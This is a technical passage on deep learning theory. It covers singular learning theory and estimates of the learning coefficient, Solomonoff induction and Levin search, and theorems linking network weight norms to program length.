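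The dead-neuron network from the previous section is far enough from any bend for the volume law to hold. Only two of its directions matter, so $K$ behaves like a sum of two squares and $\lambda = 1$, whereas counting all six weights would give $\lambda = 3$. If the second neuron is instead active but has an outgoing weight of zero, the possible bend adds a third square, so $\lambda = 3/2$. The free energies of the two regions differ by $\tfrac12\log n$, so after 10,000 examples of $6x$ the first region has about 100 times the posterior probability of the second, leaving out constant factors. *Patterning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as determining which algorithm the posterior favours when the losses are equal.

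A measure of the effective program should do this, but $\lambda$ does not separate every pair of implementations. The points $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ both have $\lambda=1/2$, although the loss is almost three times as sharp at the second. Sharpness changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent. For neighbourhoods of equal length along the ridge, the free energies at the two points differ by about half a nat, and more data does not increase the difference.

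### A preference that changes with the amount of data

The formula also describes a trade between fit and complexity. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda=2$, while solution B has a loss of 0.05 and $\lambda=50$. Their free energies are about

$$F_A = 0.10\,n + 2\log n, \qquad F_B = 0.05\,n + 50\log n .$$

With 1,000 examples these come to 114 and 395 nats, so the odds strongly favor A despite its worse fit. With 20,000 they are 2,020 and 1,495, and the odds favor B. The two are equal when $0.05\,n = 48\log n$, near $n = 8{,}700$. The switch is abrupt, with odds of about 130 to 1 for A at 8,600 examples and about 57 to 1 for B at 8,800.

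The switch can be predicted this precisely only if the terms left out of the calculation are small. If the difference between the two losses varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total difference would vary by about 47 nats, enough to move the switch by a thousand examples. The constants could move it further. The LessWrong critic raised the same doubt about whether the leading terms matter at realistic sample sizes. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, likewise expect some of the smaller terms to be significant when the solutions are programs, and call the learning coefficient a starting point.

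The switch above happens as the number of examples grows, whereas the addition network only trained for longer on the same examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) nonetheless treats grokking as a similar choice, between basins of the loss. When the memorised and general solutions both fit the data, the theory can predict which has the higher posterior probability, but not how many steps training needs to reach it.

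### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network. Even for networks with a single hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds at singular solutions. It notes that an earlier formula, valid where the set of solutions is smooth, can be far from known values of $\lambda$.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) made the theory usable in practice by defining a local version of $\lambda$, which uses only the volume in a small ball around the trained weights $w^*$, within which no other weights have a lower loss. Restricting the volume to this ball matters because training rarely reaches the best weights overall. The local coefficient doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the solution.

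Their estimator rests on a fact from statistical physics. If we draw weights with probability proportional to $\exp(-\tau K(w))$, then for large $\tau$ the average of $\tau K(w)$ approaches $\lambda$. For a parabola the average is 1/2, and for $w^4$ it is 1/4. So a computer can nudge the trained network at random, record how much the loss rises on average, and multiply by $\tau$. In practice the estimate is

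$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\bigr),$$

with $w$ drawn in proportion to $\exp\bigl(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\bigr)$. The product $n\beta$ plays the role of $\tau$, and $\gamma$ is the strength of a spring that keeps the draws near $w^*$. The sampler takes gradient steps on small batches, as SGD does, and adds random noise to each step. It therefore works on any network that people can train.

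Deep linear networks, which have no non-linear step between layers, make a good test because mathematicians know their exact learning coefficients. The smallest has two weights. With target $6x$, $\tau=10{,}000$ and a spring that allows movements of about 0.1 in each weight, a perfect sampler gives the correct estimate, 0.50, at both $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$. The estimate is worse for the cross in the table. There, a perfect sampler over the whole square gives about 0.41 at $\tau=10{,}000$ and 0.44 at a million, although the true value is 0.5. The error comes from the logarithm in the volume law and shrinks very slowly as $\tau$ grows.

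At lower values of $\tau$ the estimator measures something else. With the same spring and $\tau=1$, it returns about 0.06 at $(2,3)$ and 0.14 at $(1,6)$. The true values are still equal, but the draws now move so freely that the result reflects the sharpness of the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give the general formula for a quadratic loss. A direction with curvature $\mu$, sampled with a spring of width $r$, contributes

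$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\tau r^2\mu}{1+\tau r^2\mu} .$$

Each direction contributes close to one half to the estimate if it is steep enough for the chosen settings, and otherwise an amount roughly proportional to its curvature. A published estimate is therefore hard to interpret without its settings, which experimenters usually tune. The grokking experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed such tuning to keep the sampler stable. Two of them used spring strengths of 5 and 1, and step sizes that differed by a factor of six.

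### What the estimates showed in transformers

The first results came from small models. According to Ji and colleagues' survey, Jesse Hoogland and his collaborators showed that changes in the estimate mark stages of learning in small transformers. George Wang and his collaborators estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads in models whose mechanisms were known, and could distinguish heads with different roles. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that estimates can differ between models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) has since adapted the estimator to reinforcement learning.

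These findings support the modest claim that the estimate responds to changes inside a network that may not be visible in the loss curve. None of them shows that the estimate is accurate, because nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a transformer.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check. Their starting point is a theorem about sending data. A sender and a receiver share a network architecture, and the sender first transmits a setting of it, then the data encoded with that setting's predictions. If some setting matches the true source exactly, a suitable code needs only

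$$\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term}$$

more than a code designed by someone who already knew the source. The code gives short names to predictions that occupy a large volume of weights, because the sender can specify them with little precision. At 8,700 examples, $\lambda=2$ corresponds to about 26 bits and $\lambda=50$ to about 650.

A less formal argument connects this to a common way of shrinking models, which rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced levels. If the loss may rise by at most $\varepsilon$, the number of bits needed per weight should be about $\tfrac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\tfrac1\varepsilon$. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats per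 token. Over a long stretch of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated $\lambda$ ($R^2 = 0.98$).

This is good evidence that the estimator tracks something real in large models, but weaker evidence that the theory explains it. The theory applies as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and 0.5 nats is a large loss. Since $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ and $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$, the formula alone would allow at most half a bit per weight, which is less than two levels, so the constants it omits must matter a great deal. The formula also predicts the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, whereas the straight line is for the number of levels itself (the two can look alike over a short range). Both quantities also grew during training, so some of the correlation may only reflect training time. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the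 sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

In a stronger criticism, Ji and colleagues report that under the standard settings, the draws in a large model move each weight by several times its own size and change the model's predictions. Such draws give little information about the neighbourhood of the trained network. If the spring is strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflect the spring and give almost no information about the loss.

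They therefore measured the geometry only inside a region where predictions stay the same, and compared it with a circuit they had found separately by removing and altering parts of the model. This five-stage circuit closes nested brackets, which Pythia-1B does correctly 59.5 per cent of the time. They then measured the curvature of the loss for all 144 components (the attention heads and the blocks between them) at 154 checkpoints.

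Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its importance for the task (median rank correlation of 0.51 between neighbouring checkpoints), but most of this reflected a trend shared by the whole model. The number of constrained directions, which is closer to what $\lambda$ is meant to count, followed changes in importance across components in general, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. This is discouraging for the hope of watching a network assemble its program by tracking $\lambda$, although the result comes from a single task on which the model performs poorly.

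### Programs as singularities

Another line of work applies the theory to programs, whose structure is known, instead of networks. These programs run on Turing machines, which are simple model computers. The machine's head reads one symbol at a time from a tape, and the program is a table that specifies which symbol to write, which internal state to enter and which way to move next.

Tables are discrete, so there is no volume to measure. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) makes them continuous by replacing each entry with a probability distribution. An entry might be "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. A second machine runs this table and draws a fresh sample each time it reads an entry. After a fixed number of steps, the probability of each final state is a polynomial in the entries' probabilities. $K$ is therefore analytic,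 every correct program is a point where $K$ and its gradient are zero, and each such point has a learning coefficient.

Clift and colleagues argue that these points are typically degenerate, and give an example in which all of the solutions are. Their construction has limits that carry over to the later work. The machine that runs the tables is "pseudo-universal", meaning that it can simulate only machines with one fixed set of symbols and states, and it runs for a fixed number of steps. They searched for programs by sampling from the posterior in two small problems. They also note that gradient descent has trouble finding solutions in spaces like this, so although the construction gives programs a geometry, it doesn't model the success of SGD.

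*Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics*, Thomas Waring's master's thesis (2021), made the coefficients easier to calculate. Its main theorem is that a set of polynomials called the fibre ideal largely controls the learning process in a natural class of problems where the goal is to find a program that matches given examples. The thesis also gives methods for computing $\lambda$ from polynomials. Waring's aim is to use this geometry to distinguish algorithms that compute the same function.

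Murfet and Troiani worked out how the geometry depends on a program's structure. Their main example, detectA, accepts any string of As and Bs that contains an A. The machine starts in the state "reject", moves right past each B, and switches permanently to "accept" when it reads an A. Its table has six rows, and each row has five possible wrong entries (two symbols, one state and two directions), so the space has 30 dimensions.

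They prove that the second derivatives at a correct program depend on how single reading errors affect its output. For each possible error $i$ and input $x$, let $g_i(x)$ be the number of places in the run where making that error once would produce a wrong answer. For a polynomial $H$ that stays within constant factors of $K$,

$$\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\bigr].$$

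For detectA, with six inputs of one or two letters and two steps of running time, 24 of the 30 errors never change the answer on their own. For example, it doesn't matter which symbol the machine writes over an A, since it has already accepted. Of the remaining six errors, three affect only the input BA, in the proportions 1, 2 and 1, so to second order they act as one direction. The loss therefore curves upwards in only four of the 30 directions. As intuition suggests, one of these belongs to the error that makes the machine leave "accept" while reading an A.

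This calculation gives the second derivatives but not $\lambda$, which also depends on how the loss rises at higher order in the other 26 directions. Small changes in the three BA errors could cancel one another to second order only if some of the probabilities were negative, so this cannot happen in an actual noisy program.

Another of their theorems links $\lambda$ to reliability. Suppose errors can happen only in some chosen set of $d_J$ directions, and the program gives the right answer despite any $C$ of them. Then the learning coefficient within that set is at most

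$$\frac{d_J}{2(C+1)} .$$

The 24 harmless errors of detectA give a bound of 6 instead of 12. The theorem places no such limit on $\lambda$ when every kind of error is possible, because a program cannot correct an error in the last state it writes.

All of these values depend on the machine that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that recognises part of a program and looks up its result instead of running it, which removes that part's structure from the geometry. Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant between universal computers, but nobody has a comparable theorem for $\lambda$, and Murfet and Troiani say it is unclear what such a theorem could state.

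### Low λ and short programs

Under the conditions above, Bayesian learning provably favors low $\lambda$. This would imply a preference for simple programs only if a low $\lambda$ went with a short program, and the error-correction bound gives a reason to doubt that. Checking each step and correcting mistakes usually makes a program longer, but it can lower $\lambda$, at least when only some errors are possible.

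A function with a low learning coefficient can still have a very long description. Consider the artificial model $f_v(x) = (c+v^3)\,x$, where $c$ is a fixed number with a million random digits. If the true slope is $c$, then $K$ is proportional to $v^6$ and $\lambda=1/6$. For any other slope, even one as simple as 6, $\lambda=1/2$. So the slope with the lowest learning coefficient takes more than three million bits to write down. Nobody would build such a model, since its designer has to write $c$ into the architecture, but the theory allows it because $\lambda$ measures simplicity relative to the chosen architecture.

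The strongest link so far is the theorem by Troiani and Murfet. It concerns $M$, the probability that a universal computer fed with random bits prints a given string, which Solomonoff used to weigh all programs at once. They built a single program that picks weights at random, to finer and finer precision, and prints data according to the model's predictions. The probability that it prints any given dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's own. Since $M$ includes this program along with all others,

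$$-\log M(X^n) \le F_n + \text{a bounded term}$$

for any data $X^n$, where $F_n$ is the model's free energy. When the data meet Watanabe's conditions, $\lambda$ therefore sets how fast this limit grows beyond the total loss. The bounded term includes the length of the model's description, so in the artificial example it would contain the million digits of $c$.

A low $\lambda$ thus guarantees a short description of the data, apart from the length needed to describe the architecture. The converse doesn't hold, because the data may have a description much shorter than the right-hand side of the inequality, and a short program may have a high $\lambda$ in a given network or no weights that implement it. To support the program synthesis hypothesis, a theorem would have to show that short programs have low $\lambda$ in ordinary architectures. Lucius Bushnaq has sketched a proof of a link between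 network weights and program length, but even a complete theorem of this kind would describe a Bayesian learner, whereas networks are trained by SGD.

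## The universal prior: an ideal learner that cannot be run

Troiani and Murfet's theorem compares a network with $M$, the weighting of all programs that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Prediction with $M$ is called Solomonoff induction, and it is the model of ideal learning behind the program synthesis hypothesis. It favours short programs by definition and has a guarantee that no practical learner has. But nobody can run it, so anyone who thinks deep learning resembles it has to explain which parts also apply to a process that finishes.

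### How the ideal learner predicts

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of symbols, say zeros and ones, one at a time. Imagine a universal computer $U$ that reads a program bit by bit and prints its output as it goes, without ever erasing anything. The universal prior gives a string $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ counts the bits that the computer has read by the time it finishes printing $x$. This is also the chance that the computer prints $x$ when coin flips supply its program. The predicted probability that the next symbol is a 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

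Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101, and only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints these eight symbols followed by endless ones. The first has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of the second, so the learner predicts a 0 with 99.9 per cent probability. If a 1 appears instead, the first program no longer fits, and the learner bases its predictions on the second alone.

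Programs can also use some of their coin flips as a source of randomness, so $M$ is a weighted average of probabilistic predictors as well as of fixed sequences.

The guarantee concerns log loss. For each symbol, a predictor loses $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to that symbol, so an even guess costs one bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Let $\nu$ be any computable predictor with a description of $\ell$ bits, and let $\nu(x)$ be the product of the probabilities it gave to the symbols of $x$. The short proof in Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, starts from the fact that $\nu$ contributes one term to the average. So $M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell}\nu(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

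$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(x) + \ell ,$$

apart from a constant that depends on the universal computer. Theorists call the difference between the two losses the regret.

If a predictor has a 1,000-bit description, Solomonoff induction loses at most 1,000 bits more than that predictor, however long the sequence is. Over a million symbols, this is at most 0.001 bit per symbol. Over only 1,000 symbols, the bound is one bit per symbol, which is the loss from random guessing, so the guarantee is useless. If the predictor is always certain and always right, Solomonoff induction gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times over the whole sequence.

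### A guarantee that does not assume simple data

Some defences of Solomonoff induction rely on a worse argument, which assumes that the data are probably simple and concludes that a preference for simplicity is best. They suppose that a random program generates the data, and that each extra bit of length halves a program's probability of being chosen. No learner then has a lower expected loss than one that uses those probabilities as its prior. But the same proof works for whatever distribution generates the data. If all sequences of a million symbols were equally likely, it would show that the best learner gives every symbol the same probability at every step.

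The regret bound requires no such assumption and holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence. But it only guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as the predictors it is compared with. If the data are coin flips, they will all do badly.

A stronger promise is impossible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. We learn that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each possible output. Most people would guess $f_1(x) = x$, but $f_2(x) = x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ (modulo 19) also fits and sends 0 to 9.

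Classical learning theory recommends choosing the function from a small class. The 361 functions of the form $a_1x + a_0$ are a small class that includes $f_1$, but the 361 functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$ are an equally small class that includes $f_2$, so a bound based on counting is the same for both. Experience with earlier tasks can't justify choosing between them either, because predicting the next task from earlier ones is a problem of the same kind, and the same counting argument applies.

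The regret bound also gives less support to Occam's razor than it seems to. Any average that gives every predictor some positive weight $w$ has the same kind of bound, with an allowance of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. If we gave half of the total weight to an arbitrary million-bit program and halved all the other weights, the allowance for every other predictor would rise by only one bit. Sterkenburg concludes that $M$ is reliable because it includes every computable predictor, and doubts that simplicity adds anything to this explanation.

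Counting programs gives a partial answer to him. There are $2^\ell$ programs of $\ell$ bits, and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so their average weight is at most $2^{-\ell}$. Any prior over all programs must therefore give little weight to most long programs, though it can still favour a few of them.

### No algorithm can compute it

To calculate $M(x)$, we would need to know which programs eventually print $x$. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can identify all of them. We can keep running more programs for longer, adding $2^{-|p|}$ for each program $p$ that prints $x$. The total rises towards $M(x)$, but we never know how far below it we still are.

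The predictions are harder to approximate than the total, because each is a ratio of two rising numbers and can therefore rise or fall. Suppose we have found a 20-bit program that continues the sequence with a 0 and a 22-bit program that continues it with a 1, which gives a prediction of 80 per cent for 0. If a 15-bit program that is still running later continues the sequence with a 1, the prediction changes to 97 per cent for 1. We cannot know when such reversals will stop.

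No algorithm can list exactly the predictors that always produce their next prediction, so we can't avoid this problem by averaging over only those. Solomonoff's construction, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, also includes the programs that get stuck. It is easy to list all programs, so the total can at least be approximated from below.

Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that rules out any computable predictor with this guarantee. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we calculate the predictor's probabilities and add whichever symbol it gives the lower probability (either one if they are equal). The predictor gives that symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit every time. The sequence is still computable, because a program can carry out these steps. If the predictor's program has 5,000 bits and the rule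 for contradicting it adds 100, Solomonoff induction loses at most about 5,100 bits on the whole infinite sequence, while the computable predictor loses at least a million bits on the first million symbols.

A neural network that keeps training as it predicts is also a computable predictor, so there is such a sequence for it too. The sequence is contrived and would not turn up in ordinary data, but it rules out any theorem that deep learning will match every computable predictor up to a constant. Considering only fast rivals doesn't help because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, the rival that predicts the opposite of what the learner predicts takes about as long to run as the learner. A learner can match all rivals that run within some time limit only if it can exceed that limit itself.

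### Levin search and the speed prior

With a time limit the ideal becomes computable, but it remains hopelessly slow. The standard method is Levin search, which looks for a program whose output passes some test, such as reproducing the data. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share of the computing time equal to its weight, $2^{-|p|}$. A program of $\ell$ bits that needs $t$ steps therefore finishes by the time the whole search has taken about

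$$2^{\ell}\,t \ \text{steps.}$$

For a 100-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, this is about $10^{33}$ steps. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40 million years. If the program were ten bits longer, the computer would need about 40 billion years, or three times the age of the universe.

The Python expression `(a+b)%113` does the addition network's task in nine characters, or 72 bits. If running and checking it on the training pairs takes 10,000 steps, Levin search needs about 18 months to find it on the same computer. Training the network used about 3,800 pairs 40,000 times each, or about 150 million examples. Even at a billion steps per example, the computer would finish this training in a fifth of a second.

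Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, builds running time into the weights. Roughly, it divides each program's weight by the number of steps $t$ the program takes, which is like adding $\log_2 t$ bits to its length. A 100-bit program that runs for a trillion steps counts as about 140 bits, so it gets less weight than a 120-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps and counts as about 130. Very slow programs have so little weight that a computer can ignore them, which makes the prior computable.

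The speed prior weakens the guarantee very little for fast programs. If a 1,000-bit program prints a million symbols exactly in a trillion steps, the allowance rises from 1,000 bits to 1,040. But if the running time doubles with every symbol, the penalty grows by one bit per symbol, and the learner may do no better than guessing. The calculation still takes exponential time or worse, because a string without any pattern gets much of its weight from programs about as long as itself, and the number of such programs doubles with each added bit of length.

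### The choice of universal machine

The 72 bits in the Python example depended on a language where `%` already means "remainder". The choice of language affects both the predictions and the search time. In a language that needed 20 more bits, Levin search would take one and a half million years instead of 18 months.

If a translator between two languages takes 10,000 bits, changing the language can alter the total loss by about that much. That is 0.01 bits per symbol over a million symbols, but 2 bits per symbol over 5,000, which is more than the loss from guessing. The problem is clearest with the three examples from the unknown function, because somebody could design a universal language in which $f_2$ has a one-bit name and $f_1$ needs a long program. With that language, the ideal learner would predict that 0 maps to 9. A fourth example would decide between $f_1$ and $f_2$, but 15 quintillion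 functions would still fit all four.

Sterkenburg notes that whether the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data depends on the order in which we fix things. If we fix two machines first and then let the sequence grow, the difference between the two program lengths, divided by the length of the sequence, goes to zero. If we fix the sequence first, we can find machines on which its complexity differs by any amount. Even with two fixed machines and unlimited data, the predictions never come to agree on some sequences.

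He concludes that any computable learning method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and cut-offs. Even a predictor that always answers 1 would qualify. This matters a great deal for the program synthesis hypothesis, because the claim that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction means nothing until its proponents fix a machine and a standard of closeness.

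Sterkenburg applies this to a study by Chris Mingard and his co-authors, who drew random weights for a network and recorded which true-or-false function it computed. The probability of a function fell off roughly as $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is its length after compression by the Lempel–Ziv method, which looks for repeated blocks. He accepts this as a finding about one particular bias but sees no reason to treat it as a sign of the universal one. His caution seems right, since Lempel–Ziv would not shorten the digits of π, even though a very short program can generate them.

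### Simplicity relative to what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues propose defining simplicity relative to an information vantage point, which is everything the learner can already consult, instead of looking for a neutral language. Formally, the universal computer has a second tape, $q$, that holds this background information. The tape could contain a snapshot of the web, including interpreters for every language in use. A program's length is then the length of the shortest instructions that get it to run, given what is on the tape. For example, the title *Hamlet* specifies the whole play to somebody who knows where to find a copy.

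This makes a difference at realistic sizes. The CIFAR-10 labels total only about 166,000 bits. If a good predictor needs a 12-kilobyte software library, the old bound allows nearly 100,000 bits for the library alone. If the library is on the tape, a short address replaces it in the bound.

Their main theorem improves the bound itself. Let $p$ be the code of a rival predictor, and let $M^q$ be the universal prior with access to $q$. The amount by which the loss of $M^q$ on the data $x$ exceeds the rival's is at most

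$$\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + \text{a constant},$$

where $M^{p,q}$ can consult the rival's code as well. The logarithm measures how much $p$ reveals about the data beyond what $q$ already does. A predictor with next year's sports results written into its code can win easily, because its code contains the answers. A predictor that starts from a million random weights is different. It takes 32 million bits to write those weights down, so the old bound would allow an enormous loss, but they contain no information about the data and add almost nothing to the new one.

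The paper also proves that a short program can't be expected to create such information, even using random numbers. An engineer can pass on what she knows to a learner, but she can't invent a much better predictor than $M^q$ without already having that information.

This is a good answer to the question of which language to use, but it moves part of the difficulty into the choice of $q$, because anyone can explain any success by adding the test answers to the tape. $M^q$ is also no easier to compute than $M$. For networks, the paper suggests that $q$ might contain common computing operations before training, and the training data or the weights afterwards. This suggestion is too loose for a theorem, which would need a definite $q$.

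Architecture and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples, such as cropped images) matter a great deal in practice, which is an obvious objection to any picture of deep learning as nearly universal. In the experiments by Zhang and his co-authors, the small Inception network classified 86 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 52 per cent for a plain network of similar size. Cropping and weight decay improved the Inception network's accuracy a little further.

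Ebtekar and colleagues can reply that architecture and augmentation belong in $q$ because they are part of what engineers know. They also point out that the field has moved towards weaker built-in assumptions. Networks that assumed little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, beat hand-designed features. Networks that assume even less have since largely replaced those convolutional networks.

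The reply doesn't fully account for the gap between the two networks. Suppose that adding convolution to a plain network's training code takes 10,000 bits. That is 0.2 bit per image over 50,000 images, so the regret bound implies that a universal learner would lose very little by not having convolution built in. The drop in accuracy from 86 to 52 per cent looks much larger than that, although accuracy and log loss are different measures. The plain network probably lacked a practical way to find the solution more than it lacked information. The theory can't express this difference because it gives the learner unlimited time, and the paper leaves time limits to future work.

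### Giving up part of the ideal

Given these obstacles, proving a theorem about deep learning and short programs requires either replacing the universal prior with something weaker or identifying structure in the networks and the data that lets training find a good program without trying every program.

One weaker ideal is time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data within a set number of steps. It is computable, since a computer can run every program up to the limit, but it misses patterns that take longer to work out, and its value depends on both the limit and the machine. The search is also still impractical, since there are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits. A trained network might learn to imitate the result without the search. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an experiment by Jordi Grau-Moya and his co-authors, who generated sequences with random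 programs under a time limit and trained a network to predict them. They add that the training sequences can't be the whole reason for the network's success on new ones, since many functions would fit the same sequences, so the network must have had a useful bias before training.

Circuit size, the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit for a function, fits neural networks more closely than program length does. A limit on circuit size also limits running time, and circuit size is computable for any function with a fixed number of inputs. But circuits have no loops, so a short program that runs for a long time may need a huge circuit. Nobody knows a fast general way to find the smallest circuit.

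A theorem could also restrict the programs to a narrow class, which sometimes makes the search easy. Context tree weighting, a compression method from the 1990s, predicts each bit from up to a fixed number of earlier bits. It averages over every possible rule for how far back to look in each situation. If the limit is ten bits, there are about $10^{181}$ such rules. But how far to look when the last bit was a 0 is a separate choice from how far to look when it was a 1, so the sum over all rules splits into products of smaller sums. The method therefore has to update only 11 points in a tree for each new bit. It calculates the average exactly and has a regret bound against every rule, but it misses any pattern that depends on bits more than ten places back.

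Nobody has yet found a counterpart to those products in neural networks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) links the best weights under weight decay to the most probable function under a universal prior, but it doesn't show that training reaches those weights. If standard cryptography is secure, whatever lets training avoid the search can't work for every short program, so part of the explanation has to be in the data.

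## Theorems that tie network weights to program length

Musat's theorem comes close to the program synthesis hypothesis because it connects program length to weight decay, which engineers already use. It gives the smallest weights with which a network can compute a given function. For functions whose shortest program is long, that minimum depends almost entirely on the program's length.

### The smallest weights that compute a function

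An ordinary transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how long it can compute. Musat considers looped transformers, which apply the same block again and again. The network gains one blank position of working space with each pass and stops when a particular neuron becomes positive, so it can run for as long as a computer program can. Every weight $\theta_i$ must be a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, within a fixed range. For every computable function $f$ that always gives an answer,

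$$\min_{\theta\ \text{computes}\ f}\ \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p}\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)} .$$

With $p=2$, the numerator on the left is the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay reduces. Dividing by $\delta^p$ expresses this sum in units where a weight of size $\delta$ counts as one and a weight of $3\delta$ as nine. The sign $\sim$ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. If the shortest program for $f$ has $10^6$ bits, or 125 kilobytes, then $\log_2 K(f)$ is about 19.9 and the formula gives about 50,000 units.

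A network made only of weights 0 and $\pm\delta$ would then have 50,000 non-zero weights, each accounting for about 20 bits of the program. Almost all of those bits can come from the weight's position rather than its value. A single non-zero weight in a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns could be in any of $2^{20}$ places, so specifying its position takes 20 bits.

The proof has two halves. One turns any network into a program, which shows that the norm can't be much smaller than the formula says. It begins by deleting every neuron without a non-zero incoming weight, since such a neuron always outputs zero. If $N$ non-zero weights remain, there are at most about $N$ neurons, so no matrix has more than about $N$ rows or columns. The program is then a fixed simulator followed by a list of the non-zero weights. Recording how many belong to each row takes a few bits per weight, recording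 each one's column takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and recording the values takes a number of bits proportional to the norm. Write $U$ for the norm in units. Since every non-zero weight costs at least one unit, $N$ is at most $U$, and the program has at most

$$U\log_2 U + \text{a constant}\times U \ \text{bits.}$$

Suppose a network with only 10,000 units could compute our million-bit function. The list of positions would take about 133,000 bits. Unless the rest of the description took more than 80 bits per unit, we would have a program much shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

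The other half starts with a program and builds a network, storing the program in the pattern of zeros of a large matrix $W$. Each entry of $W$ is 0 or $\delta$, and each pattern stands for one string of bits. To read the pattern, the network keeps a pointer to the current row and another to the current column. In each pass, the neuron for row $i$ computes

$$\max\bigl(0,\; W_{ij} + \delta r_i - \delta\bigr),$$

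where $j$ is the current column and $r_i$ is 1 for the current row and 0 for the others. The result is $\delta$ only if the row is the current one and the entry is non-zero, so adding up these neurons gives exactly the entry at the pointers. The network writes it into its working space and moves the pointers on. When it has read the whole matrix, a fixed set of further weights decodes the program and runs it, in the way a computer runs a file. These extra weights become negligible next to the stored pattern as the program gets longer.

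Both halves give the same leading term, which is unusual for a result of this kind, but they approach it very slowly. For a program of a million bits, the proof uses a matrix with about 2,500 rows and columns. A pattern of that size needs about 146,000 non-zero entries to hold a million bits, nearly three times the 50,000 in the formula, and the proof's more cautious count allows 375,000. Even for a program of $10^{12}$ bits, the proof's count is about twice the formula's. The network would also need more than six million passes to read the million-bit program before it could start processing the input. The formula is uninformative for addition modulo 113, because the program is so short that the fixed machinery would outweigh it.

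The assumption of a fixed step $\delta$ also ensures that a limit on the norm limits the number of non-zero weights, because every non-zero weight has size at least $\delta$. If weights could be arbitrarily small, a limit on the norm would not limit their number. For example, in the two-weight network $w_1w_2x$ with target $6x$, the smallest sum of squares is 12. We could replace this network with 100 copies in parallel, each contributing $0.06x$ with two weights of about 0.245. The sum of squares would still be 12, but there would be 200 non-zero weights instead of two.

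In practice the steps are very fine, which makes the theorem weak for a real trained network. Suppose a network has a million weights of size 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.001. Each weight adds 400 to $U$, so $U$ is 400 million, and the first half of the proof guarantees a program of about 11 billion bits. Writing the weights down directly takes only about 11 million bits if they range from −1 to 1. Also, the theorem describes the network with the smallest possible norm, and ordinary training might end far from that.

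### What follows for generalisation and weight decay

A network with a short description has a bound on its test error, as in the compression results described earlier. Musat uses the list of non-zero weights as the description. If a looped transformer fits all $n$ training examples perfectly, then with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ its error rate on new examples is below

$$\frac{U\log_2 U + C\,U + \ln(1/\epsilon)}{n},$$

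where $C$ is a constant that the paper doesn't calculate. With 50,000 units and ten million examples, the first term is about 8 per cent, and each unit of $C$ adds half a percentage point. With one million examples, the first term alone is 78 per cent. The bound doesn't depend on how many weights are zero, so making a network larger does no harm by itself. It applies only to networks that stop on every input, and no general procedure can check that.

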